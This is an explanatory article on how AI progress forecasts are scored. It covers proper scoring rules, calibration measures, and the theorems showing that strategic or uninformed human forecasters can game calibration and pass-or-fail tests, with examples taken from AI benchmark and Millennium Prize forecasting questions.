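# Scoring AI timeline and capability forecasts when forecasters have reasons to game the score

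## How forecasts are scored and what forecasters may want instead

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) come in two main forms. A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an outcome is, such as a 30% chance that some AI system reaches a given test score this year. A timeline forecast spreads probability over the dates on which a stated milestone might arrive. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast and outcome into a score, which forecasting platforms, researchers and funders use to decide whom to believe. Meteorologists developed the best-known rules in the 1950s to get honest forecasts from people and compare their accuracy (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). Whether a rule achieves either aim depends on how forecasters respond to it. Forecasters whose pay, rank or funding depends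 on looking accurate have a reason to report numbers that will look good, which may differ from the numbers they believe.

### One question, from wording to score

In August 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI is to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. The panel consists of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a million-dollar prize for each, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey.

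A question like this needs resolution rules, which are written in advance for deciding the outcome later. That decision is called the question's resolution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) who also works on the panel, goes through the rules in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. An AI's help would count as substantial if five specialist mathematicians would agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably not achievable without it. The problem would count as solved once the Clay Institute had declared it solved. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

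In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Mayland gave 2%, 40% and 80%. The 2% came directly from the resolution rules, because a Yes by the end of 2027 required a solution published before the end of 2025, and nobody had one.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, produced by about ten thousand AI agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force drives the fluid. Three days later, the Clay Institute said that the problem had apparently been settled and that it would take its time over the evaluation, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day, according to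 Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The institute has still not decided about the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

Two years from September 2026 is September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve No unless someone changes the rules. The 2030 question is uncertain because the institute took seven years after publication to recognise the one earlier solution, and another seven-year delay would run past 2030.

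The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. If the 2027 question resolves No, Mayland's 2% scores 0.02² = 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% scores 0.10² = 0.01. Mayland will deserve the better score, but the 2% was a forecast of how the question would resolve, and anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI could do by 2027 would have been badly misled.

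### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. A 50% forecast gets −0.69.

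Three resolved AI questions illustrate the Brier and log scores. At the start of 2025, 421 forecasters took part in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Among other things, they estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own published risk ratings for its models during the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports median forecasts of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three questions resolved Yes. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. The log scores are −0.51, −0.43 and −1.20, an average of −0.72. Under both rules, the median forecasts did slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on every question would have done, entirely because of the 30% forecast. Three questions are too few to conclude much.

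Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster who reports their true belief gets the best expected score. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise it is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's report doesn't affect the second term on the right. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Reporting q therefore gives a better expected score than any other report, which makes the rule *strictly* proper. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p < q and negative when p > q, so the maximum is again at p = q, the forecaster's actual belief.

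Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely but considers reporting a different probability. The last column of the table shows the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, which is the measure many people would think of first.

| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
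| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 90% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.04, which erases their entire advantage over someone who knows nothing and reports 50%. On the log score, reporting 90% gives them a worse expected score than reporting 50% would.

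Absolute error rewards exaggeration because the expected error is linear in the reported probability. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports p has an expected error of q + p(1 − 2q). When q is above 50%, this falls as p rises, so the best report is 100%, and when q is below 50%, the best report is 0%. Sensible forecasters on a platform that used absolute error would therefore report 0% or 100% even when they were unsure.

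Requiring a rule to be proper does not determine which rule to use. Witkowski and colleagues note that there are infinitely many proper rules, since every strictly convex function yields one, and two of them can disagree about who forecast better. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave each of them 60%. Another gave nine of them 99% and the tenth 0.1%. The second forecaster does better on the Brier score, where lower is better (0.10 against 0.16), but worse on the log score, where higher is better (−0.70 against −0.51). The Brier score can never exceed 1 on a single question, while the log score has no floor. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. How heavily to penalize a mistake made with near certainty is a judgement that depends on what the forecasts are for.

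### Calibration, and what it leaves out

People often judge forecasters by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a neural network that diagnoses tumours. The network is calibrated if 40% of the cases to which it assigns a 40% chance of malignancy are malignant, and likewise for every other probability it gives.

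If a forecaster is well calibrated, readers can take the probabilities at face value, but the forecaster may still know very little. Suppose 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions about AI resolve Yes. Forecaster A answers 50% to every question. Forecaster B answers 90% to 50 of them, of which 45 resolve Yes, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 resolve Yes. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts could help anyone decide what to prepare for, because they separate likely events from unlikely ones.

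The Brier score reflects this difference. If a fraction f of all the questions to which a forecaster gave probability p resolved Yes, the algebra of the proof still holds with f in place of q, and the average score for that group is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term is the calibration error. The second is small when the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups where nearly all or nearly none resolve Yes. A and B both have zero calibration error, but the second term is 0.25 for A and 0.09 for B.

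A good Brier score and good calibration are different things. Hartline and colleagues call the average squared error truthful, meaning that forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting. But they don't count it as a measure of calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster like A stays at 0.25 no matter how many questions there are. The standard calibration measures, by contrast, are not truthful, because a forecaster who repeats the overall average every time can look better calibrated than one who reports the true probabilities.

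### What propriety assumes about the forecaster

The proof assumed that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. This rules out caring about risk. A forecaster who is paid in proportion to the score and dislikes gambling will report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because at 50% the Brier score is the same whatever happens. It is harder to ensure that forecasters care about nothing besides the score. Witkowski and colleagues observe that payment by proper score is rare outside experimental laboratories, and that most real settings are competitions in which only the top ranks win anything.

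Small lies are also cheap. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 75% gives up 0.0025 in expected Brier score, so another motive does not have to be strong to move the number. The common ones are these:

- A prize for first place pays for beating everyone else, which favours extreme forecasts that win big in some outcomes and fail in others.
- A forecaster who wants a reputation for knowledge may report a bold number because a bold number looks like inside information, long before anyone can check it.
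- Publicity goes to the striking date, and few journalists quote a wide distribution.
- Someone trying to persuade an audience, whether to regulate, to fund or to calm down, can pick the forecast most likely to have that effect.
- Anyone with money riding on the outcome, or on how investors react to the forecast, may stand to gain far more from that than from the score.

None of these requires conscious dishonesty. A sincere advocate who rounds up each time produces the same numbers as a cynical one.

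The persuasion motive is strong in AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, argue that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent and signal urgency to regulators, which may speed up the development they predict. The proof of propriety does not cover this effect either, because it assumes that the report does not change the probability q.

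### Why AI forecasts are hard to score

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts score best on average, but that advantage may only become clear over many questions. The forecaster in the earlier example, who rightly believes 70% but reports 90%, will outscore someone who reports 70% on any one question 70% of the time. After ten independent questions, the forecaster who exaggerates is still ahead or level about 38% of the time, and it takes roughly 85 questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. The AI Digest survey had eleven questions, and they were not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) tend to move together, perhaps because one underlying capability drives them. Similarly, LEAP's three dates for the Millennium problems yield three scores from what is close to a single event.

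Luck can look like skill under these conditions. The AI Digest forecasters' median for the best 2025 score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the question resolved at 40.7%. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 15 people forecast the same quantity in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Their median was 65.7%, and they put only a quarter of their probability below 52%. The first group looks excellent and the second poor, but both judgments rest on a single outcome.

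Forecasters who agree on the facts can still disagree about what a question means. The panellists who gave high probabilities on the Millennium question tended to read "substantially assist" broadly, and those who gave low ones read it narrowly, so some of their disagreement was about the wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter and requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude towards the Riemann proof and released it as computer code, so that result could satisfy LEAP's wording but not Metaculus'. For broader milestones, different definitions can produce forecasts decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

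A benchmark can also change while a question about it is open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so scores from before and after the update come from different tests. Sometimes a question has no outcome to score. The AI Digest survey's fourth risk question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. Metaculus annulled the part of its 2026 question group *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* that covered FrontierMath's hardest tier, and resolved the parts on other benchmarks.

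Long waits for resolution also weaken scoring, and they make it nearly useless for the largest questions. Nobody has a track record on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, because no forecast of its arrival has resolved. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. The Metaculus question on the Millennium problems is scheduled to resolve in 2070. A forecaster who will be scored then, if at all, has little reason to care more about the score than about press attention this week.

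Finally, many of the best-informed forecasters work at the companies whose progress they are forecasting, and those companies sometimes control the outcome. OpenAI sets the risk ratings that the AI Digest survey asked about. It also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Such interests are a reason to be suspicious of a forecast, but they don't make it wrong. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. That June the Clay Institute's president said AI was very far from having anything serious to say about any of them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 20 months after the first statement and 15 months after the second. Hassabis had the wrong company and was off by a couple of months, but he was much closer than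 the Clay president, who had no commercial interest in the outcome.

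## Calibration tests and how to pass them without knowledge

A tester can check a forecaster's calibration using only the forecasts and the outcomes, without a theory of AI progress or an opinion about the right probabilities. This is useful because people in the field disagree about both. But a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test whatever the outcomes are, and forecasters who do know something can often improve their results by reporting numbers they don't believe.

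### What the test checks

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for a yes-or-no event in each of a long series of periods, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. The tester splits the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and rounds every forecast to the midpoint of its interval. For each midpoint, the tester calculates how often the event happened in the periods with that forecast. Under the definition in the economist Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, the forecaster passes if every such fraction ends up within 1/(2m) of its midpoint in the long run. Midpoints the forecaster almost never uses don't count. With ten intervals, events forecast at 65% have to happen between 60% and 70% of the time.

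Testers who want a number instead of a verdict can use the average distance between forecast and frequency. If the forecaster gave probability d in n(d) of the T periods, and a fraction a(d) of those ended in Yes, the calibration score is the sum over all d of

(n(d)/T) × |a(d) − d|.

Zero is perfect. Machine-learning researchers call this the expected calibration error.

An informed forecaster, who knows the true probabilities and reports them, passes in the long run. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that forecasters whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. If their probabilities are also the true ones, they will in fact be calibrated with probability one. This holds even when the events aren't independent, because the outcome minus its true probability has an expected value of zero whatever has happened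 so far. The average error within each group therefore shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

The result also holds for other selections of periods, as long as the tester decides whether to include a period before seeing its outcome. In an example from Dawid, a forecaster who has seen r Yeses in n periods always reports (r + 1)/(n + 2). This forecaster only tracks the overall average, but passes the basic test whenever that average converges. If Yeses tend to come in runs, a tester can expose the forecaster by selecting only periods that follow a Yes, where the frequency of Yeses will be higher than the forecast.

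### Fixed rules fail, random ones pass

Dawid doubted, without ruling it out, that any forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no fixed rule can be. For any rule that turns the history so far into a forecast x, there is a possible world where the event's true chance is 1 − x when x is above one half, and x + ½ otherwise. A forecast of 80% then goes with a chance of 20%, and the frequencies never match the forecasts. In a simpler example, the event happens whenever the rule gives less than 50% and fails to happen otherwise, so every group of forecasts is off by at least 50 percentage points. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) adds that deterministic forecasters can still pass laxer tests, in which neighbouring forecasts count as nearly the same.

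Both of these worlds work only because the forecast is predictable. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses each forecast partly at random can be almost sure of passing the calibration test on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about them. Hart reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that many editors rejected their paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to appear.

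Hart's own proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent, the rainmaker, who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, they could pass the test by working out each day's chance of rain under that strategy, rounding it and announcing it. So every rainmaker strategy has a good reply. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to games with finitely many moves and players who may randomise. It implies that if every opposing strategy has a reply that achieves a certain result, a single random strategy achieves that result against all of them. The forecaster can use this strategy without knowing what the rainmaker is doing.

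Hart also shows that after N³ periods the forecaster can guarantee an expected calibration score of at most 1/N. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 10 percentage points therefore takes 1,000 periods, and 5 points takes 8,000.

### One algorithm on eight weeks of outcomes

Hart proves that a strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Pomatto constructs one for the coarsest version of the test, which has two intervals and so two possible forecasts, 25% and 75%. A forecaster passes this version if at most half of the events forecast at 25% happen and at least half of those forecast at 75% do.

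The forecaster keeps two tallies, both starting at zero. (They are rescaled versions of Pomatto's.) The deficit D is the number of Noes minus the number of Yeses among the 75% forecasts. The excess E is the number of Yeses minus the number of Noes among the 25% forecasts. A positive tally means that the forecaster is currently failing in that group. The rule has three parts:

1. If D is zero or less, forecast 75%.
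2. Otherwise, if E is zero or less, forecast 25%.
3. If both are positive, forecast 75% with probability E/(D + E) and 25% with probability D/(D + E).

Suppose the question each week is whether any company will release a model that tops a certain leaderboard. A forecaster can pass a calibration test on these questions without knowing what a leaderboard is.

| Week | Chance of forecasting 75% | Forecast | Outcome | D afterwards | E afterwards |
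|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | No | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 25% | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 75% | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 75% | No | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 25% | No | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 25% | No | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 25% | No | 1 | −1 |

After eight weeks, two of the five events forecast at 25% have happened, which is good enough. One of the three forecast at 75% has happened, and one more Yes would be good enough.

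The rule works in the long run because the tallies grow much more slowly than the number of weeks. When both tallies are positive and the outcome is No, a 75% forecast raises D² + E² by 2D + 1, and a 25% forecast changes it by −2E + 1. Weighting these changes by the probabilities in part 3 cancels the terms in D and E, so the expected rise is exactly 1. If the outcome is Yes, the signs swap and the expected rise is again 1. When the forecast is certain, the relevant tally starts at zero or below, so the sum of squares (counting only positive tallies) rises by at most 1. After T weeks its expected value is therefore at most T, and the expected size of either positive tally is at most √T. After 10,000 weeks that is 100, or 1% of the weeks, and the share keeps falling. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, provided that each week's outcome doesn't depend on that week's random draw.

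Pomatto notes that the algorithm extends directly to finer intervals. Dawid suggested letting the tester pick out extra sets of periods, which makes the test harder, but researchers have found strategies that pass many of these versions too. A similar minimax argument shows that a forecaster without knowledge can pass a much wider class of tests than calibration.

A proper scoring rule is harder to game. If the weekly events were fair coin flips, this forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.25² + 0.25 = 0.3125, worse than the 0.25 for reporting 50% every week.

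### Why knowledgeable forecasters misreport

Calibration scores also give informed forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 fair coin flips and honestly says 50% each time. The forecasts add up to 50 heads, but the actual number will differ from that by about 4 on average. That counts as a calibration error of 4 percentage points, even though the forecasts were perfect.

The forecaster can shrink the gap by shading later forecasts to cancel earlier errors. They could say 60% when heads are ahead of the forecast total, 40% when heads are behind and 50% when the two are level. This cuts the expected gap from about 4 to about 1.3. On a chart that groups all forecasts between 35% and 65%, this forecaster will usually look better than the honest one. The shading worsens the expected Brier score by up to 0.01 per flip. Dawid knew of this kind of cheating and pointed out that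 other selections of periods could expose it. Here the tester could separate the 60% forecasts from the 40% ones and find about half heads in both groups. But each group would hold only about 50 flips, so chance alone would often produce errors nearly as large as the 10-point error the tester is looking for.

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, give an example where a forecaster eliminates calibration error by misreporting what they know. Events come in blocks of three: a fair coin landing heads, then something that certainly won't happen, then something that certainly will. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. A strategic forecaster also starts with 50%. If the coin lands heads, they say 50% for the event they know won't happen, and if it lands tails, they say 50% for the event they know will. Exactly half of the events forecast at 50%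 then happen, so the calibration error is zero. With 33 blocks, the honest forecaster has an expected gap of about 2.3 between the number of heads and the number forecast. The strategic forecaster doubles their Brier score, because in every block they say 50% for an event whose outcome they already know.

Haghtalab and colleagues examined the standard calibration measures and found that none was close to truthful. One of these, the smooth calibration error, treats neighbouring forecasts as nearly the same. For any T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, such as coin flips, an honest forecaster has a total smooth calibration error of order √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of log T.

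Forecasters can pass a calibration test by repeating the overall average, even without feedback. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, the true probabilities are scattered between one third and two thirds. Honest forecasts all differ slightly, so each group of identical forecasts contains a single event, and the expected calibration error is at least 33 points, while someone who says 50% every time has an error close to zero.

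### Repairs, and what they guarantee

Haghtalab and colleagues fix this by scoring a random subset of the periods, in which each period has a 50% chance of inclusion, and averaging the smooth calibration error over all such subsets. A forecaster who says 50% on an event whose outcome is certain, to cancel an earlier error, no longer knows whether the error and the correction will both count. In the three-event example, the gap among the scored 50% forecasts has a variance of 1/8 per block whether the forecaster is honest or strategic, so the lie gains nothing. In general, honest forecasting has an expected penalty of at most a constant times the lowest penalty any strategy could achieve, and the constant is the same for every distribution of outcomes and every length of series. A forecaster may still gain something by lying, but not the huge amounts possible under the older measures.

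Randomisation helps the forecaster in Foster and Vohra's theorem and the scorer here. The forecaster's random draws keep the outcomes from being matched against the forecast. The scorer's random sample keeps forecasters from knowing which of their errors need repair. But the scorer's sample does nothing to keep out the ignorant. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a forecaster with no knowledge can hold the new penalty to order √T on any sequence, and honest forecasts of fair coins also incur a penalty of that order. (Contest organisers can use randomness in yet another way, by awarding prizes through lotteries.)

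Random sampling also leaves some incentives to lie in place. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) studies U-calibration, a measure meant to protect people who act on forecasts. It measures how much worse off anyone could be for following the forecasts than for following the best fixed probability, chosen in hindsight. Suppose half of the events have a true probability of 20% and the other half 80%. Someone who acts only when the forecast exceeds a threshold slightly above 20% will ignore the first half, and would have done better to act on those events if, by luck, slightly more than 20% of them happen. This gives honest forecasts an expected penalty of order √T.

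A forecaster who exaggerates uncertainty by reporting 40% and 60% instead of the more extreme true probabilities has an exponentially small expected penalty, because every forecast has a safety margin. If the true probability is 20%, anyone who ignored the 40% forecasts would regret it only if more than 40% of those events happened, which is very unlikely. Scoring a random subset doesn't help, because the forecaster isn't correcting earlier errors.

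Qiao and Zhao's alternative is subsampled step calibration. For every possible cut-off, the scorer adds up outcome minus forecast over the sampled periods with forecasts at or below the cut-off, then takes the largest absolute total. This protects decision-makers and penalises hedging. For independent events, honest forecasting is within a constant factor of the best possible strategy. When events depend on earlier ones, the guarantee requires some random noise in each true probability. If the noise has size c, the factor is of order √log(1/c), plus a term that grows only as a power of log(T/c). Some such condition is unavoidable, because no measure can protect decision-makers, give low penalties for honest forecasts of fair coins and still be close to truthful if an adversary can set the probabilities with unlimited precision.

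In August 2025, Hartline and colleagues found a perfectly truthful measure for a simpler setting, where the forecaster submits all forecasts at once and the outcomes are independent. For each boundary between 0 and 1, the scorer splits the forecasts into those below it and the rest, adds up forecast minus outcome in each part, and squares each total. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all boundaries.

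This is truthful because the variances of independent events add. The expected square in each part is the square of the total misreport plus the sum of p(1 − p) over the events in that part. The p(1 − p) terms have the same total however the forecasts are split between the two parts, so forecasters can't reduce the contribution of luck by regrouping their forecasts. They can only reduce the misreport, and honest forecasts bring it to zero. For 100 fair coin flips, honest forecasts have an expected error of 0.0025, while a forecaster who always says 60% has an expected error of 0.0125. Knowledge does little to improve the score, though. On a fixed set of questions, a forecaster who gives every question the set's true average probability does exactly as well as one who gives each question its own true probability.

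AI surveys that collect all their answers in January fit the first condition, but they rarely fit the second, because scores on AI benchmarks tend to move together. Suppose a single model release will settle two benchmark questions, so that both resolve Yes or both resolve No, with a 50% chance of each. Honest reports of 50% on both questions have an expected error of 0.25 on Hartline and colleagues' measure. Reports of 20% and 80% have an expected error of 0.20, so a forecaster who knows the questions are linked does better by lying.

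Hartline and colleagues left open whether a perfectly truthful measure could exist when forecasts come one at a time. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proved that no such measure can also tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones in the long run, even when events are independent. Suppose forecasters give the probability of heads on fifty fair coin flips, all fifty land tails, and the next fifty events are certain to happen. An honest forecaster switches from 50% to 100%, so none of the events she gave 50% happened. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% has a perfect calibration record, because half of the hundred events happened. The chance of fifty tails is one in 2⁵⁰, so the expected gain from misreporting is tiny, but the proof shows that some gain of this kind always remains.

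Gokul and colleagues also show how close to truthful a measure can get. Their measure counts smooth calibration error (averaged per forecast) only above a threshold that allows for luck, and adds a small multiple of the average squared error. For a long series of T forecasts, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) times the lowest possible one, where the scorer chooses α between 0 and ½. With α = ¼ and a million forecasts, the honest penalty is less than one part in a million above the lowest possible. But the threshold and the weight on squared error are both T^(−α), which for 100 forecasts and the same α is 0.32. A forecaster whose every probability was 30 points too high would usually stay under that threshold, and most of their penalty would be a scaled-down Brier score. Few AI forecasters have a record much longer than 100 forecasts, so the scorer might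 as well use the Brier score.

### Reading an AI forecaster's calibration chart

A calibration chart plots how often events happened against the probability the forecaster gave them, so perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points far from it may mean that the forecaster is badly calibrated or just unlucky. With ten independent questions at 70%, even an informed forecaster's observed frequency has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Linked questions increase this error. If someone rightly gives 70% to twenty benchmark questions that a single model release will settle, the chart will show either 100% or 0%. Dawid's theorem doesn't apply to this forecaster, because it assumes that forecasters learn each outcome before making the next forecast.

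A calibration chart close to the diagonal is weak evidence of knowledge, though it is reassuring if it covers many separate questions and the forecaster had no reason to manage it. A forecaster can usually fake such a chart by quoting the past rate of Yes on similar questions. Foster and Vohra's algorithm isn't needed, because ordinary AI questions don't come from an adversary. Reporting the forecaster's Brier score with the chart, alongside the score for quoting that rate every time, would show whether the forecaster added anything. It also helps to know whether all the forecasts were final before the first question resolved, because a forecaster who keeps making new ones can use them to offset earlier errors in the chart.

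Someone with no knowledge of AI can even remove the calibration error from another person's forecasts. Hart describes a result he obtained with Foster, which they call "calibeating". A forecaster who sees each of a rival's forecasts before making their own can, in the long run, beat the rival's Brier score by the rival's squared calibration error. If an AI expert has a Brier score of 0.20, of which 0.03 is calibration error, such a forecaster can get close to 0.17 and have a better-looking calibration chart than the expert, using only what the expert's forecasts reveal about AI.

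## Pass-or-fail tests of a single forecaster

Forecasters can fake calibration, and Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that they can also fake their way through any other test that gives a verdict by a fixed date and rarely fails someone who knows the true probabilities. If a test must meet those two conditions, it doesn't help to check the frequencies after every run of Yeses, compare the forecasts with those of a simple model, or require forecasters to pass fifty such checks at once.

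### The model

The tester first announces a test. The forecaster then announces a theory, which gives a probability to every possible history of outcomes. A theory contains much more than one forecast per question. Ten yes-or-no questions that resolve one after another have 1,024 possible histories, and a theory needs 1,023 separate probabilities to give the chance of a Yes on each question after every possible run of earlier outcomes. Once the outcomes arrive, the tester passes or fails the forecaster by the rule she announced. In effect, her test lists, for each theory, the histories on which she will reject it.

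The tester doesn't know the true probabilities, so she wants a test that is fair whatever they are. An informed forecaster, who reports the true probabilities, should pass with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small, such as 5%. Most statistical tests have this kind of guarantee.

The strategic forecaster also knows nothing about the true probabilities, but may pick a theory at random. The test is manipulable if some random way of picking theories passes with high probability on every history. That probability comes entirely from the forecaster's own draw, so the forecaster can be confident of passing without any view about what will happen. (The outcomes must not react to the theory once it is public.)

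If a test has a deadline and passes informed forecasters with probability 1 − ε, a strategic forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 1 − ε as they like, whatever happens. Sandroni proved this for testers who look only at the forecasts made along the history that occurred. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) covers testers who examine the forecaster's whole theory.

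### The minimax argument

With a single yes-or-no question, an uninformed forecaster doesn't need to randomise to pass. If informed forecasters must pass at least 95% of the time, the tester can fail someone after a Yes only if they gave Yes a probability of 5% or less, and after a No only if they gave Yes 95% or more, so anyone who says 50% passes whatever happens.

Ten questions give the tester more histories to choose from. If the forecaster says 50% every time, each of the 1,024 histories has the same probability under that theory, and the tester can reject any 51 of them, such as those with nine or ten Yeses, without breaking her guarantee. Any fixed theory may fail on some histories in this way, so the forecaster has to choose randomly among many theories. Hart's argument about the rainmaker, applied to an arbitrary test, proves that this can always work. If the opponent who picks the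 history had to reveal her probability of picking each one, the forecaster could announce those probabilities as a theory. The forecaster would then be reporting the true law, and the tester has guaranteed that anyone who does so will pass with probability 95%. By the minimax theorem, a single random strategy therefore passes with probability of about 95% against anything the opponent does, even picking one particular history for certain.

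Sandroni uses Ky Fan's 1953 extension of the minimax theorem because there are infinitely many theories. The extension requires the chance of passing to vary smoothly enough with the opponent's strategy, which a deadline ensures.

The argument depends on the fact that a lottery over probability laws is itself a probability law, which Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, consider the deeper reason for the result. Whatever mixture the opponent chooses, the forecaster could have announced it. The argument can fail if the tester rules out some theories in advance, but the tester then risks ruling out the true one.

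The tester can't fix the problem by adjusting ε. If she makes the test harsher, so that informed forecasters pass only 80% of the time, strategic forecasters can still guarantee themselves about an 80% chance of passing. If she collects more data so that informed forecasters pass 99% of the time, that guarantee rises to about 99% too.

### Ruling out one history

The minimax theorem proves that a strategy exists but doesn't show how to construct it. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a test for which the strategy is very simple. The tester picks a benchmark theory that gives every history some probability, and passes the forecaster if the forecaster's theory gave the history that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark did. This likelihood-ratio test looks demanding because the forecaster has to beat the benchmark.

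The forecaster picks one history at random, with equal chances, and announces the benchmark's probabilities conditional on that history not happening. The chosen history then has probability zero, and every other history has a slightly higher probability than under the benchmark. The forecaster fails only if the chosen history occurs. With n yes-or-no questions, the chance of this is 2^(−n), whatever the outcomes are.

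Suppose the benchmark treats ten questions as fair coin flips, so each history has probability 1/1,024. A forecaster who knows nothing about the questions can rule out one history and give each of the others probability 1/1,023. If the benchmark is right, the forecaster has a 1,023/1,024 chance of passing, or about 99.9%, and beats the benchmark's likelihood by about 0.1% when they do. If they ruled out ten Noes, their first forecast is 50.05% for Yes, and after the first Yes they forecast 50% on every remaining question, as the benchmark does.

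Pomatto's test isn't fair to informed forecasters. If the questions really are fair coin flips, an honest forecaster reports the same probabilities as the benchmark, ties with it and fails every time. The tester could fix this by failing only forecasters who gave the actual history less than 5% of the probability the benchmark gave it. An informed forecaster would then have less than a 5% chance of failing, because the benchmark's probabilities for all possible histories add up to 1. But anyone could pass the revised test by copying the benchmark.

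### A longer record

A tester might drop the deadline and keep testing until the forecaster fails. Olszewski and Sandroni's delay theorem limits how much this helps. For any test that passes informed forecasters with probability 1 − ε, and any number of periods m, a strategic forecaster can avoid rejection through period m with probability as close to 1 − ε as they like, whatever the outcomes.

The proof gives the test a deadline by having the tester stop at period m and pass everyone she hasn't yet rejected. The new test is more lenient than her original one, so informed forecasters still pass it often enough, and the earlier theorem applies.

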